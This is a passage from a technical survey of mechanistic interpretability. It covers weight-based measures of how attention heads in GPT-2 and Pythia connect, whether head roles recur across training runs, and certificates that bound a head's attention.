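Even a perfect match can have a low score: two heads in GPT-2 small that shared all 64 of their directions and used them equally would score only 0.125. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* proves that the squared score averages exactly $1/d$ when the heads' directions are random, which puts chance at about 0.036 in this model. Comparing trained heads with chance rules out little, because most pairs differ from it. For key composition in GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and 34 per cent scored more than two below. The paper therefore compares each pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart, and selects 1,051 links from 28,512 candidates.

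Li avoided choosing a threshold by ranking all earlier heads by key composition for each of several known induction heads. In GPT-2 small, previous-token head 4.11 ranked first for induction heads 5.1 and 5.5, out of 60 earlier heads, and for 6.9, out of 72. In Pythia-410m, previous-token head 5.2 ranked first for 8.6, 10.9 and 11.14, out of 128, 160 and 176 earlier heads respectively. *The Communication Map* also found that 4.11 ranked first for all five induction heads it identified in GPT-2 small, but it used the same score on the same model, so this mainly confirms the calculation. Path patching on the "Mary and John" task provides better support, because it had already traced the induction heads' input to 4.11 and 2.2. Li reports only the top head, so we don't know where 2.2 ranks.

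Researchers can also use links to sort heads into groups. In *The Communication Map*, one group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. Fixing the outputs of the whole group at their averages removed 94.7 per cent of the benefit that GPT-2 small gets from seeing a random sequence repeated. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent, and fixing random sets of heads, matched to the group in size and layers, removed a median of 1.9 per cent. This is good evidence that some of the other 25 heads matter for induction. A stricter control would have fixed the five induction heads together with 25 random ones, since fixing random heads may do more damage when the induction heads are also fixed.

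### When the signal is narrow

In an earlier paper, *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of GPT-2 heads known to interact did not reliably get higher composition scores than random heads. Many of these pairs came from the "Mary and John" circuit, where inhibition heads steer a name mover head away from the repeated name.

A rough calculation shows how the score could miss such a link. Suppose two heads use their 64 directions equally, share exactly one, and are otherwise randomly aligned. Their score rises only from 0.036 to about 0.039, a change that the variation between trained heads could easily hide. Scoring only the writing head's shared direction gives 0.125.

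Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into 64 channels, and scored each channel separately. One channel of inhibition head 8.6 had a score for query composition with name mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for that head's channels. Removing the highest-scoring channel from an inhibition head usually reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent, though it had little effect for head 7.3. They could also move the name mover's attention between the first and second name by changing the strength of a single channel in head 8.10.

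The same approach linked a duplicate-token head to the inhibition heads through value composition, but it did not find a comparable channel for key composition between previous-token and induction heads. This may be because the two signals need different numbers of directions. An inhibition head only has to indicate "first name" or "second name", which takes one direction, whereas a previous-token head has to indicate which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many. The score for the whole matrix would then detect the previous-token signal better than the score for any one channel. If so, Li's result and that of Merullo and colleagues are compatible, and an analyst should compute both scores.

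### The Projection Kernel

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, from January 2026, criticises the composition score for giving most weight to a head's strongest directions. The Projection Kernel measures only how much two subspaces overlap. For key composition, let the columns of $B_w$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that the earlier head can write to, and let $B_r$ do the same for the directions that the later head's keys read. Then

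$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert B_w^\top B_r \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d_h} \cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces. If the subspaces share $k$ directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the result is $k$. In GPT-2 small it runs from 0 to 64, and random subspaces average 5.3.

Suppose the previous-token head in the small case writes three times as strongly to the third coordinate as to the fourth. If a later head's keys read equally from the second and third coordinates, the composition score is 0.67. If they read equally from the second and fourth, the score is only 0.22. The Projection Kernel is 1 in both cases, because the later head shares one direction with the previous-token head either way.

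There is also an argument for including strength. *The Communication Map* points out that a key direction that no query matches cannot affect attention. The composition score gives such a direction no weight, but the Projection Kernel counts it in full because it leaves out the later head's query weights.

To compare the measures, the January paper used each one to rank all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, then checked how well each ranking put heads with known roles near the top. Of the 144 heads, 36 had known roles, mostly from the "Mary and John" task. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0.25 for a random one.

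| Link from an earlier head's output to | Projection Kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The Projection Kernel does better on all three, and on average the composition score is hardly better than chance. A version of the composition score that uses only the two matrices behind the Projection Kernel averaged 0.303, so most of the gain seems to come from ignoring strength. But for values, a different similarity measure reached 0.428, well above both. The Projection Kernel also averaged higher than the composition score in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

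A measure can score well on this test by picking out labelled heads, even if the pairs it picks are not connected. The test also favours measures that suit one circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that the composition score may capture other kinds of link. The main comparison did not multiply the normalisation gains into the weights, although both Li and *The Communication Map* did. The researchers found that preprocessing the weights changes the composition score substantially, so the low figures may partly reflect this choice.

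Some of the pairs with the greatest overlap were expected, such as inhibition head 8.10 with the queries of name mover 9.6. Others suggest new links, such as one from suppression head 10.7 to the queries of 11.10, the other suppression head. Some known links did not appear, including those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads.

The most unusual head was 4.7. Its values read directions that many earlier heads write to, and its output overlaps with what many later heads read. From this, the researchers guessed that it attends mostly to its own position, and running the model confirmed this. The head could be relaying information to later layers, but information in the residual stream stays there anyway, so it isn't clear what the head adds. The researchers did not test removing it.

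The output of previous-token head 4.11 also overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads. This makes Li's ranking less specific than it looks, because 4.11 could also rank first for heads that have nothing to do with induction. Li could test this by counting how often it does.

Newer architectures affect the two measures differently. In grouped-query attention, heads that share keys have the same Projection Kernel values for key composition, but their composition scores can differ because their queries differ. Under RoPE, the rotation does not change the subspace that the keys read, so the Projection Kernel is the same at every distance, while the usual composition score describes only distance zero.

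### Induction without a visible token

In an ordinary language model, an induction head can form its query from the current token. In a masked diffusion model, every hidden position has the same embedding, so the query must use information from other positions. *Induction in Both Directions*, from July 2026, traced how small attention-only models of this kind do this. In the first layer, one head attends from the hidden position to the token on its left, and another to the token on its right. Induction heads in the next layer attend to a position with the same neighbour and copy the token there.

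The researchers replaced layer normalisation with a fixed scaling, which let them split each attention score exactly according to which earlier component supplied the query and which supplied the key. If the first-layer head copies $u_i$ to the hidden position and $u_j$ to the position with the answer, the relevant term is

$$(u_i W_{OV}^{w})\;W_{QK}^{r}\;(u_j W_{OV}^{w})^\top .$$

Across six models, this term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term stayed below 2.4. The same first-layer head therefore takes part in both query and key composition. *The Communication Map* omits this two-sided term because the term's normalised size cannot exceed that of either one-sided link. Someone using such a map could see both links without realising that the induction head depends on their combination.

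Ablation experiments supported this account. The researchers built prompts in which the left neighbour supported one answer and the right neighbour another, and the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the head that reads the left neighbour shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right one, and removing the other head did the reverse. This is stronger evidence of a working connection than a composition score, but it is not purely static, because the split uses the first-layer heads' outputs on actual prompts.

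A model's behaviour alone does not show which links between heads to expect. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the "Mary and John" task. A model with two heads in a single layer, where composition is impossible, solved the task perfectly. A two-layer model with one head per layer relied mainly on query and key composition.

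### From a link to a working circuit

None of these scores depends on where the earlier head attends. If the writing head in the small case attended to its own position instead of the previous one, its score with the induction head would still be 0.71, but the pair would find duplicate tokens. To identify induction from weights, an analyst therefore also needs evidence that the earlier head attends to the previous token and that the later head copies what it attends to.

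A high score also does not show that the model uses the link. Like $\rho$, the scores do not depend on which directions are common among real stream vectors, so the earlier head may seldom write along the shared directions. Path patching can test whether a link carries information on a given prompt.

The layers between the two heads can change what the later head reads. A head's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading information and writing back its negative. MLPs can also turn a head's output into something new for later heads to read, and because MLPs are nonlinear, we can't include these indirect routes by multiplying weight matrices. Normalisation is less of a problem when we rank earlier heads by their connection to one later head, because at any position it rescales all their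 contributions by the same factor. Over a chain of several heads, though, the factors multiply and vary with the input.

Longer chains also become too numerous to examine. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, 380,160 chains of three and more than 10 million chains of four, even without distinguishing the kinds of composition at each step. With twice as many layers, there would be about 220 million chains of four. An analyst needs a reason to look at a particular chain, such as a behaviour it might explain.

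## Whether the same roles recur across training runs

Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small is a previous-token head. Training the same architecture again on the same data with a new seed would produce a model that predicts text about as well but has different weights. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 4.11 to do the same job in the retrained model. That model may still have a previous-token head, the head may sit at a similar depth, and the same weight features may mark it, but these are separate questions. An auditor who learned to read roles on one model and wants to read them on a retrained version needs the weight features to carry over as well as the role.

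*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways heads in two models can correspond. The heads may do the same thing, be at similar positions, form at similar times in training, connect to other heads in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. Trott's experiment covers timing and position but does not test the weights.

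### When and where previous-token heads form

Most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine extra runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for *PolyPythias* (2025). A new seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled and packed into sequences. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters whose loss spiked during training. But answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately with those of a reference run (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5). The trained models therefore do not all compute the same function, and some of their heads may do different things.

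Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the previous token in English stories, using nine training runs at each of four model sizes. At every size, the strongest previous-token attention rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Most of the 16 checkpoints came from the flat stretch before the rise, so these correlations mainly show that the rise comes at about the same point. In larger models, the rise came slightly earlier and reached a higher level.

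The heads' depth was less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others (counting from one).

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for an apparently different role. They looked for heads that help settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as one that attends from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". In all nine extra runs of the 14-million-parameter model, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

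These may be largely the same heads that Trott found. The informative word always came just before the noun, so any previous-token head would get a high score. In the original model, Rivière and Trott checked for this by changing "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb". The strongest head moved most of its attention to "of", while another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". They did not repeat the check on the nine extra runs, so those runs are better evidence for a recurring previous-token head than for a recurring disambiguation head.

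They also say the runs used the same sequence of tokens, but van der Wal and colleagues reshuffled the text for each seed. Either the starting weights or the data order could therefore account for the difference between layers 3 and 4.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared model sizes instead of seeds in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They extracted circuits for four tasks from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training, and scored their heads for known roles. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. In the 160-million-parameter model, individual heads later gained or lost these roles while the model's overall method stayed the same. The study used one run per size, so it can't isolate the effect of a seed. Still, roles that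 recur across a fortyfold range of sizes would probably recur across seeds too.

The same role can affect the task differently in different models. In GPT-2 small, suppression heads work against the right answer to the "Mary and John" sentences. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help in Pythia because they lower the logit of the wrong name.

### How many heads carry an answer

A task that one head handles in one run may take several in another. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The price of knowing how a network computes* on ten runs of Pythia-160m, again with the "Mary and John" task. Using pairs of prompts with different right answers, they copied the outputs of some heads at the last position from the first prompt into the second. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then preferred the first prompt's answer in more than 90 per cent of pairs.

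| Smallest sufficient set of heads | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (the smallest found) | 1 |

All ten runs were 91 to 99 per cent accurate. A sharp cut-off can turn a small difference between runs into an extra head, but some of the differences were large. The best single head was enough for 99.4 per cent of prompts in one run and only 23.6 per cent in another.

Two checkpoints of one run can differ almost as much as two separate runs. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the best head's share fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent during training, while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent.

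Agreement between runs also depends on the model. Five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained with the same recipe but different seeds, each needed exactly two heads. GPT-2 small itself needed three, but its training recipe was different, so the seed may not explain the extra head. The counts don't show what the heads do, so runs with one, two and three sufficient heads might all use name movers and divide the work differently among them.

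### Matching heads by their attention patterns

In the largest study of refits, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (February 2026) asked whether each head in one refit has a close counterpart in the others, without starting from a list of roles. They trained 1,210 GPT-like models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations were small, covering every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and either Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. The other two were GPT-2 small with each optimiser. They trained 50 refits of each small configuration and 5 of each GPT-2 small configuration.

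They ran every model on 100 prompts and recorded each head's attention matrix. To compare head $i$ of refit $m$ with head $j$ in the same layer of refit $n$, they flattened the two matrices into vectors and averaged the cosine similarity over the prompts. With $s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$ for this average and $N$ for the number of refits, the stability of head $i$ is

$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\,\max_j\, s_{ij}^{(m,n)} .$$

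In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. The least stable layer was also near the middle in the other 8-layer models and in GPT-2 small. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer of the other refit, most heads still found their best match at the same depth. Heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in neighbouring layers, which is consistent with the split between layers 3 and 4 in the small Pythia runs.

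#### What best-match scoring can hide

Suppose a layer has three heads. The table gives invented similarities between heads 1, 2 and 3 of one refit and heads A, B and C of another.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **2** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **3** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Heads 1 and 2 both match best with A, and head 3 matches best with B. Their scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.77 even though C has no partner. If each head must have a different partner, the best arrangement is 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C, and the average falls to 0.60. Without that requirement, the average also depends on which set of heads we start from. The best matches for A, B and C score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.67.

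The order of the heads doesn't affect Bali and colleagues' score, so they argue that it makes one-to-one matching (usually done with the Hungarian algorithm) unnecessary. Without one-to-one matching, several heads in one refit can match the same head in the other. That is acceptable if we only want to know whether a role exists in the other refit, since one previous-token head there is enough. But a high average score doesn't show that two refits have the same collection of heads.

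Adding candidates can raise the score but never lower it. If a fourth head D had similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, it would become head 3's best match and the average would rise from 0.77 to 0.80. If similarities were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best match would be 0.75 with 3 candidates, 0.89 with 8 and 0.94 with 16. Real similarities are not spread like this, but the expected best match still rises with more candidates. Bali and colleagues acknowledge this effect when they search across layers. It could help explain why the gap between stable and unstable layers was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8.

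#### The missing chance baseline

A stability of 0.70 means little without a baseline for unrelated heads, which Bali and colleagues do not give. Such a baseline is easy to calculate for some measures. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) takes the $K$ most important heads on different prompts and measures the overlap between two sets as the number of heads they share divided by the number in at least one set. It compares this overlap with $K/(2N-K)$, roughly what two random sets drawn from $N$ heads would give, which is 0.06 for 16 heads out of 144.

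For attention matrices, the baseline depends on the length of the prompt. Take one head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see and another that always attends to the previous token. (At the first position, both can attend only to that position.) On a prompt of $n$ tokens their cosine similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n}{n}},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The two heads behave differently at both lengths, but on the short prompt they look almost as similar as the average best match in layer 5. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 words, and attributed this to greater variation in how tokens interact. Some of the fall must be arithmetic, because short prompts make almost any two heads look alike.

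The study's closest thing to a baseline compares each head with the other heads in its own layer of the same model. Heads in the middle layers were the most distinctive, while those in the early and late layers were so alike that almost any partner would have given a high score. The middle-layer dip in stability may therefore partly reflect greater variety among the heads, and not only a failure of roles to recur. One could separate the two effects by taking each head's stability and subtracting its similarity to its best match among the other heads in its layer.

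#### Weight decay, the residual stream and importance

Unlike Adam, AdamW applies weight decay separately from the ordinary update. Replacing Adam with AdamW made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them. It made little difference to the shallower models with MLPs, and perplexity hardly changed. Two developers could therefore train models with similar perplexity whose heads recur to different degrees.

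Bali and colleagues suspected that growing weights cause the instability, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query-weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. (The two-layer results are uninformative, since two points always lie on a line.) But the size of the query weights is not an invariant, and the correlation may have a simpler explanation. Larger query and key weights make attention sharper, and two sharp patterns that differ slightly have a lower cosine similarity than two flat ones. Weight decay could therefore raise the stability scores just by flattening attention. A baseline from mismatched heads, computed separately for each optimiser, would show how much of the improvement remains after accounting for this effect.

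The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every comparison. Bali and colleagues measured its stability with centred kernel alignment, which is high when inputs that lie close together in one model's stream also do so in the other's. This measure ignores rotations of the stream and has a different scale from the cosine of two attention matrices, so the size of the difference in stability is hard to interpret. The general finding is still plausible, since Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the stream and also found that linguistic information stayed similar across seeds.

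The study's most worrying claim for auditors is that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. To test this, the researchers set each head's output to zero, measured the rise in perplexity, and correlated that rise with stability within each layer. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, with a trend towards negative values in later layers. In a layer of eight heads, a single correlation must exceed about 0.7 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The trend warrants further study but does not yet justify believing that the most important heads are the hardest to find again.

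### The same head numbers in five runs

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer with 16 heads in four layers to recognise jets (sprays of particles produced by collisions) that come from top quarks. They trained it with five seeds and ranked the heads in each run by the damage from setting each one's output to zero. The same six heads, by number, ranked highest in all five runs, in slightly different orders. Rai and Ganguly take this as evidence that the circuit reflects the task and the data, not the random starting weights.

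If the starting weights did differ, the result would be very surprising. Heads with the same number in different layers share a bias, so one can't reorder each layer separately, but one can renumber the heads throughout the model in 24 ways without changing what it computes. Even if exactly the same circuit formed in every run, the other four runs would use the same numbers as the first with probability $(1/24)^4$, or about 1 in 330,000.

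The spread of the scores across seeds is also oddly uniform. The standard deviation was between 0.050 and 0.056 for every head, whether the head's average importance was 1.49 or −0.11. It would probably vary more from head to head if the five models had formed their circuits independently.

Rai and Ganguly say they trained "five independent models with random seeds 0 through 4". They don't specify whether the seed set the starting weights, the order of the data or both. The most likely explanation is that all five runs started from the same weights, in which case the study shows that the circuit recurs when only the later randomness in training changes. Comparing the models' weights at step zero would show whether the runs started from the same weights.

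### Blocking one solution

Even if a role appears in every run, different weights may produce it. Li tested this by training small models while penalising particular features of their QK matrices. The models had two attention layers, four heads per layer and no MLPs. In each training sequence, a random rule determined the next token from the current one 90 per cent of the time, and the rest was noise. The rule changed with every sequence, so a model could not memorise it and had to find what had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. This takes a previous-token head and an induction head.

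One penalty pushed the antisymmetric part of each QK matrix towards zero, and the other did the same to RoPE's sine terms. Li trained five seeds of each version and recorded when the circuit formed.

| Position scheme | Penalty | Average steps until the circuit formed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 600 |
| Learned | Antisymmetric part | 1,740 |
| RoPE | None | 940 |
| RoPE | Antisymmetric part | about 1,560 |
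| RoPE | Sine terms | about 1,300 |

Every version eventually performed the task as well as the unconstrained models and had strong previous-token and induction heads. The penalties only caused delays. Every run with the antisymmetric penalty was slower than every unpenalised run with the same position scheme, and runs with the sine penalty were slower in nearly every such comparison.

The heads reached the same behaviour in different ways. With learned positions, the unconstrained models used an antisymmetric solution, in which a position scores highly with the one before it but not the reverse. The penalty forced them to use a symmetric one, in which a position scores highly with both neighbours and the mask removes the later one. This was the most harmful change, and Li had predicted the opposite.

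The RoPE models that lost their sine terms could use a similar method. A sum of cosines gives the same score one place ahead as one place back, but the mask excludes the token ahead. A head can make this sum peak at a distance of one by combining planes that turn at different speeds. The previous-token heads in these models did so, with a phase share (the fraction of RoPE-dependent weight in the sine terms) of only 0.005.

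In the other constrained RoPE models, the QK matrix was almost perfectly symmetric, with an antisymmetric fraction of at most 0.005. Yet these heads preferred the previous token just as the unconstrained ones did, because their phase share was 0.52. The QK matrix describes only distance zero, where the sine terms vanish, so a search for directional QK matrices would have missed all of these heads.

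So none of these weight features is necessary for the role, at least in models this small. But Li's penalties were artificial, and the delays suggest that ordinary training favors one solution, which it finds faster. If so, models retrained without the penalties and with the same position scheme might usually share the same weight features. The favored solution may also change with model size or the amount of training, since Li found that previous-token heads are more symmetric in large pretrained models with learned positions than in the small models trained without penalties.

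### Testing weight labels across seeds

No published study appears to have read role labels from the weights of one run and tested them on other runs that differ only in seed. Trott, Bali and colleagues, and He and colleagues all ran their models to compare heads. Li followed weight features through training in two Pythia sizes, with one run of each. MAPS, which scores heads from their OV tables, covered six models that differ in much more than their seeds. Tran and colleagues came closest, finding that most of the visible difference between retrained attention layers comes from their coordinates. But they froze the rest of each network, which fixed both the layer's input and the output that later layers required.

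The models for a proper test already exist. One could use the ten Pythia runs with 410 million parameters, each with 384 heads:

1. Choose the weight scores and cut-offs on one run only. For previous-token heads the score could be the phase share, for name copiers the MAPS relation score, and for induction heads the composition score with an earlier previous-token head.
2. Fix the cut-offs and label the heads of the other nine runs without running them.
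3. Run those nine models and measure what the labelled and unlabelled heads do, both on repeated random tokens and on ordinary text.
4. Compare the results with two baselines: labels from random matrices, and the real labels shuffled among the heads of each layer. If shuffled labels do as well, the scores detect depth and not the role.
5. Remove the labelled heads of each run together, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers.

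The cut-offs should be fixed values rather than percentiles. A rule that labels the top 15 per cent of heads would label 58 heads in every run, even in a run with no previous-token head. The two runs with loss spikes should be reported separately, since an auditor may well encounter a model whose training went badly. Because the runs share a vocabulary, one could also compare the heads' token tables directly and check whether heads with similar tables behave alike. This comparison should match heads one-to-one.

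The number of runs matters more than the number of heads, because heads in one run share their training. If the labels worked in all nine test runs, the failure rate in new runs could still be as high as 28 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Bali and colleagues have released the weights of their refits, with 50 for each small configuration. If the labels also worked in the other 49, that limit would fall to 6 per cent. Their models use learned positions and Pythia uses RoPE, so testing both would also show whether labels carry over between seeds equally well under each scheme.

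## What can be proved about a head

A label that holds in many training runs could still fail in the next one. A proof about a head removes that doubt, but only for what the proof covers. A certificate therefore has to state the property, the set of inputs and any assumptions, such as a limit on the length of the stream vectors. "Head 4.11 is a previous-token head" is too vague to prove. A more precise claim, which may well be false, is that head 4.11 gives the previous token at least half of its attention on every text of up to 1,024 tokens.

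### Bounds from weights alone

Suppose that all of a head's attention scores, after scaling, lie between $-s$ and $s$. Among $n$ tokens, one token gets the largest possible share of attention when its score is $s$ and all the others score $-s$. That share is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + (n-1)e^{-s}} = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2s}} .$$

With 101 tokens, the limit is 6.9 per cent for $s = 1$ and over 99 per cent for $s = 5$.

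Normalisation lets us calculate $s$ from the weights. Once we fold the gains into the weights, LayerNorm gives every vector a length of at most $\sqrt d$. No score can then exceed $\sigma d/\sqrt{d_h}$ in size, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the QK matrix. For GPT-2 small, this bound is $96\sigma$ if we ignore biases. A head with $\sigma = 0.01$ therefore cannot concentrate on one token among 101, but for a head with $\sigma = 0.052$ the bound rules out almost nothing.

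*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit using the spread $\delta$, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which is at most $2s$. It also proves that in a model with a fixed vocabulary, any softmax head that can see the whole text must spread its attention ever more thinly as the text grows. To give one token half its attention over $n$ tokens, a head needs a spread of at least $\ln(n-1)$, which is 4.6 for 101 tokens and 11.5 for 100,001. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for a head that concentrates on a small group of tokens.

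On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured average spreads of 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. With a spread of 5.7, a head that could see all 4,000 tokens would give no token more than 7 per cent of its attention. But some heads had much larger spreads, up to 32.7 in the 7B model. Measurements on one text also can't certify what a head will do on another.

Their bound on the spread multiplies the largest singular values of the query and key weights, but this product can change when the weights are replaced with equivalent ones. For the two-dimensional head from the earlier symmetry example, it is 11.8 for the original weights and 63.7 for the equivalent ones. The largest singular value of the QK matrix is 10.1 in both cases, so it gives a better bound. With RoPE, however, the QK matrix applies only at distance zero. The product still gives a valid bound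 at every distance, because rotations don't change lengths, but we should first choose the equivalent weights that make it smallest.

These bounds make it much easier to certify that a head cannot do something than that it does. If $s = 1$, the head cannot attend mainly to the previous token in any 101-token text. If $s = 5$, the bound allows this but does not prove it. To prove that the head does attend to the previous token, we would have to show that this token's score is higher than all the others on every input, which depends on the directions of the vectors as well as their lengths. A head without biases cannot do this for every possible vector, as explained earlier. A positive claim therefore has to be restricted to a smaller set of inputs, and it is hard to describe exactly which vectors real text can produce in a middle layer. Bento's proposition about $\rho$ is also a negative claim,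 that a head cannot change its scores between the sampled distances when $\rho$ is zero.

### Certificates around a prompt

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the inputs to a small neighbourhood of a real prompt. They let every coordinate of every token's embedding change by at most a radius $\epsilon$, and try to prove that the same token keeps receiving the most attention.

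Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to show that no other token's score can overtake the leader's. They write each coordinate as its original value plus $\epsilon\alpha$, where $\alpha$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. A score multiplies a query by a key, so the difference between a rival's score and the leader's is a quadratic polynomial in the $\alpha$s. With two coordinates, it might be

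$$-1 + 0.3\alpha_1 - 0.2\alpha_2 + 0.1\alpha_1^2 - 0.2\alpha_1\alpha_2 .$$

The last four terms can contribute at most 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The difference is therefore never above $-0.2$, and the rival cannot overtake the leader. Doubling the radius doubles the linear terms and quadruples the quadratic ones, which raises the bound to 1.2, so the certificate fails. (GPT-2 normalises the vectors before a head reads them, which adds an error term.)

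Keeping the whole polynomial preserves cancellations that would disappear if we bounded the queries and keys separately. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, at a radius of 0.001, this method certified 70.2 per cent of cases, compared with 52.3 per cent for simple intervals. A search found perturbations that changed the top token in 27.3 per cent of cases, so even a perfect method could have certified at most 72.7 per cent.

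The method can also bound the total attention on a chosen group of tokens, using the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose there are three tokens, and separate bounds put their weights between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The lower bounds already sum to one, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token has the largest weight. Without the sum constraint, the bounds would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

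#### Two duplicate-token heads

Wang and colleagues had labelled heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 small as duplicate-token heads. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name, looking at attention from the name's second occurrence.

| Head | Unmodified prompts passed | Certified at 0.0005 | Certified at 0.001 | Certified at 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
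| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

The paper describes the difference as invisible to inspection of single inputs. The certificates do show a much larger difference than the unmodified prompts do, but head 0.1 was already less reliable on those prompts.

A head can also be stable without having the role in its label. Heads 0.3 and 0.4, which were not on Wang and colleagues' list of duplicate-token heads, both kept their certificates on all 60 prompts at 0.001 and on 54 at 0.002. A head that always attended to the first token would also be stable. In a tiny model with two heads, the researchers took high stability as a sign that a head was doing little. Average accuracy under attack over 20 seeds was 84.5 per cent when they removed the more stable head, compared with 78.5 per cent when they used gradients to choose which head to remove. A certificate therefore supports the duplicate-token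 label only if it also establishes that the stable target is the earlier copy.

The neighbourhoods are very small. The two closest token embeddings in BERT-tiny's vocabulary differ by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differ most. Radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of that distance, so the certificates would not cover even a one-word replacement. The researchers did not repeat this calculation for GPT-2. Each certificate also requires a clean prompt to start from, and a new prompt needs a new certificate. The guarantee is most relevant against an attacker who can alter embeddings directly.

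Zhang and colleagues built larger sets for BERT-tiny, each from five paraphrases of a sentence, with spreads up to 3,500 times the usual radius. Across three such sets, one head kept its top token in 43 to 57 per cent of cases and the other in 0 to 57 per cent. Certificates over paraphrases come closer to what we expect of a role label, which should survive a change of wording, but they still cover only mixtures of the chosen paraphrases.

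Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used sets based on synonyms to test feature dictionaries, which researchers also use to explain attention. In a dictionary for layer 6 of GPT-2, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would stay among the strongest, even after retraining the dictionary to be more robust. The model itself may be part of the cause, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21 per cent of the time.

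#### Deeper layers and larger models

After layer 0, the input to a head is no longer a simple function of the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues approximate the earlier layers by a linear map around the prompt and add an error term for what the approximation misses. A proof requires the largest possible error in the neighbourhood, but they estimate it from 30 sampled points and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. When they used a factor of 1.5 to certify GPT-2's next-token predictions, an attack changed two certified predictions, so they raised the factor to 2. They found no further counterexamples in 450 tests of model outputs. This is good evidence that the estimate is usually large enough, but the results are not proofs.

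They also give an error bound that needs no sampling, but it is much looser. In a four-layer toy model, the sampled estimate, including its safety factor, was never more than 1.33 per cent of that bound. Using the bound would make the certificates real proofs, but far fewer heads would probably pass.

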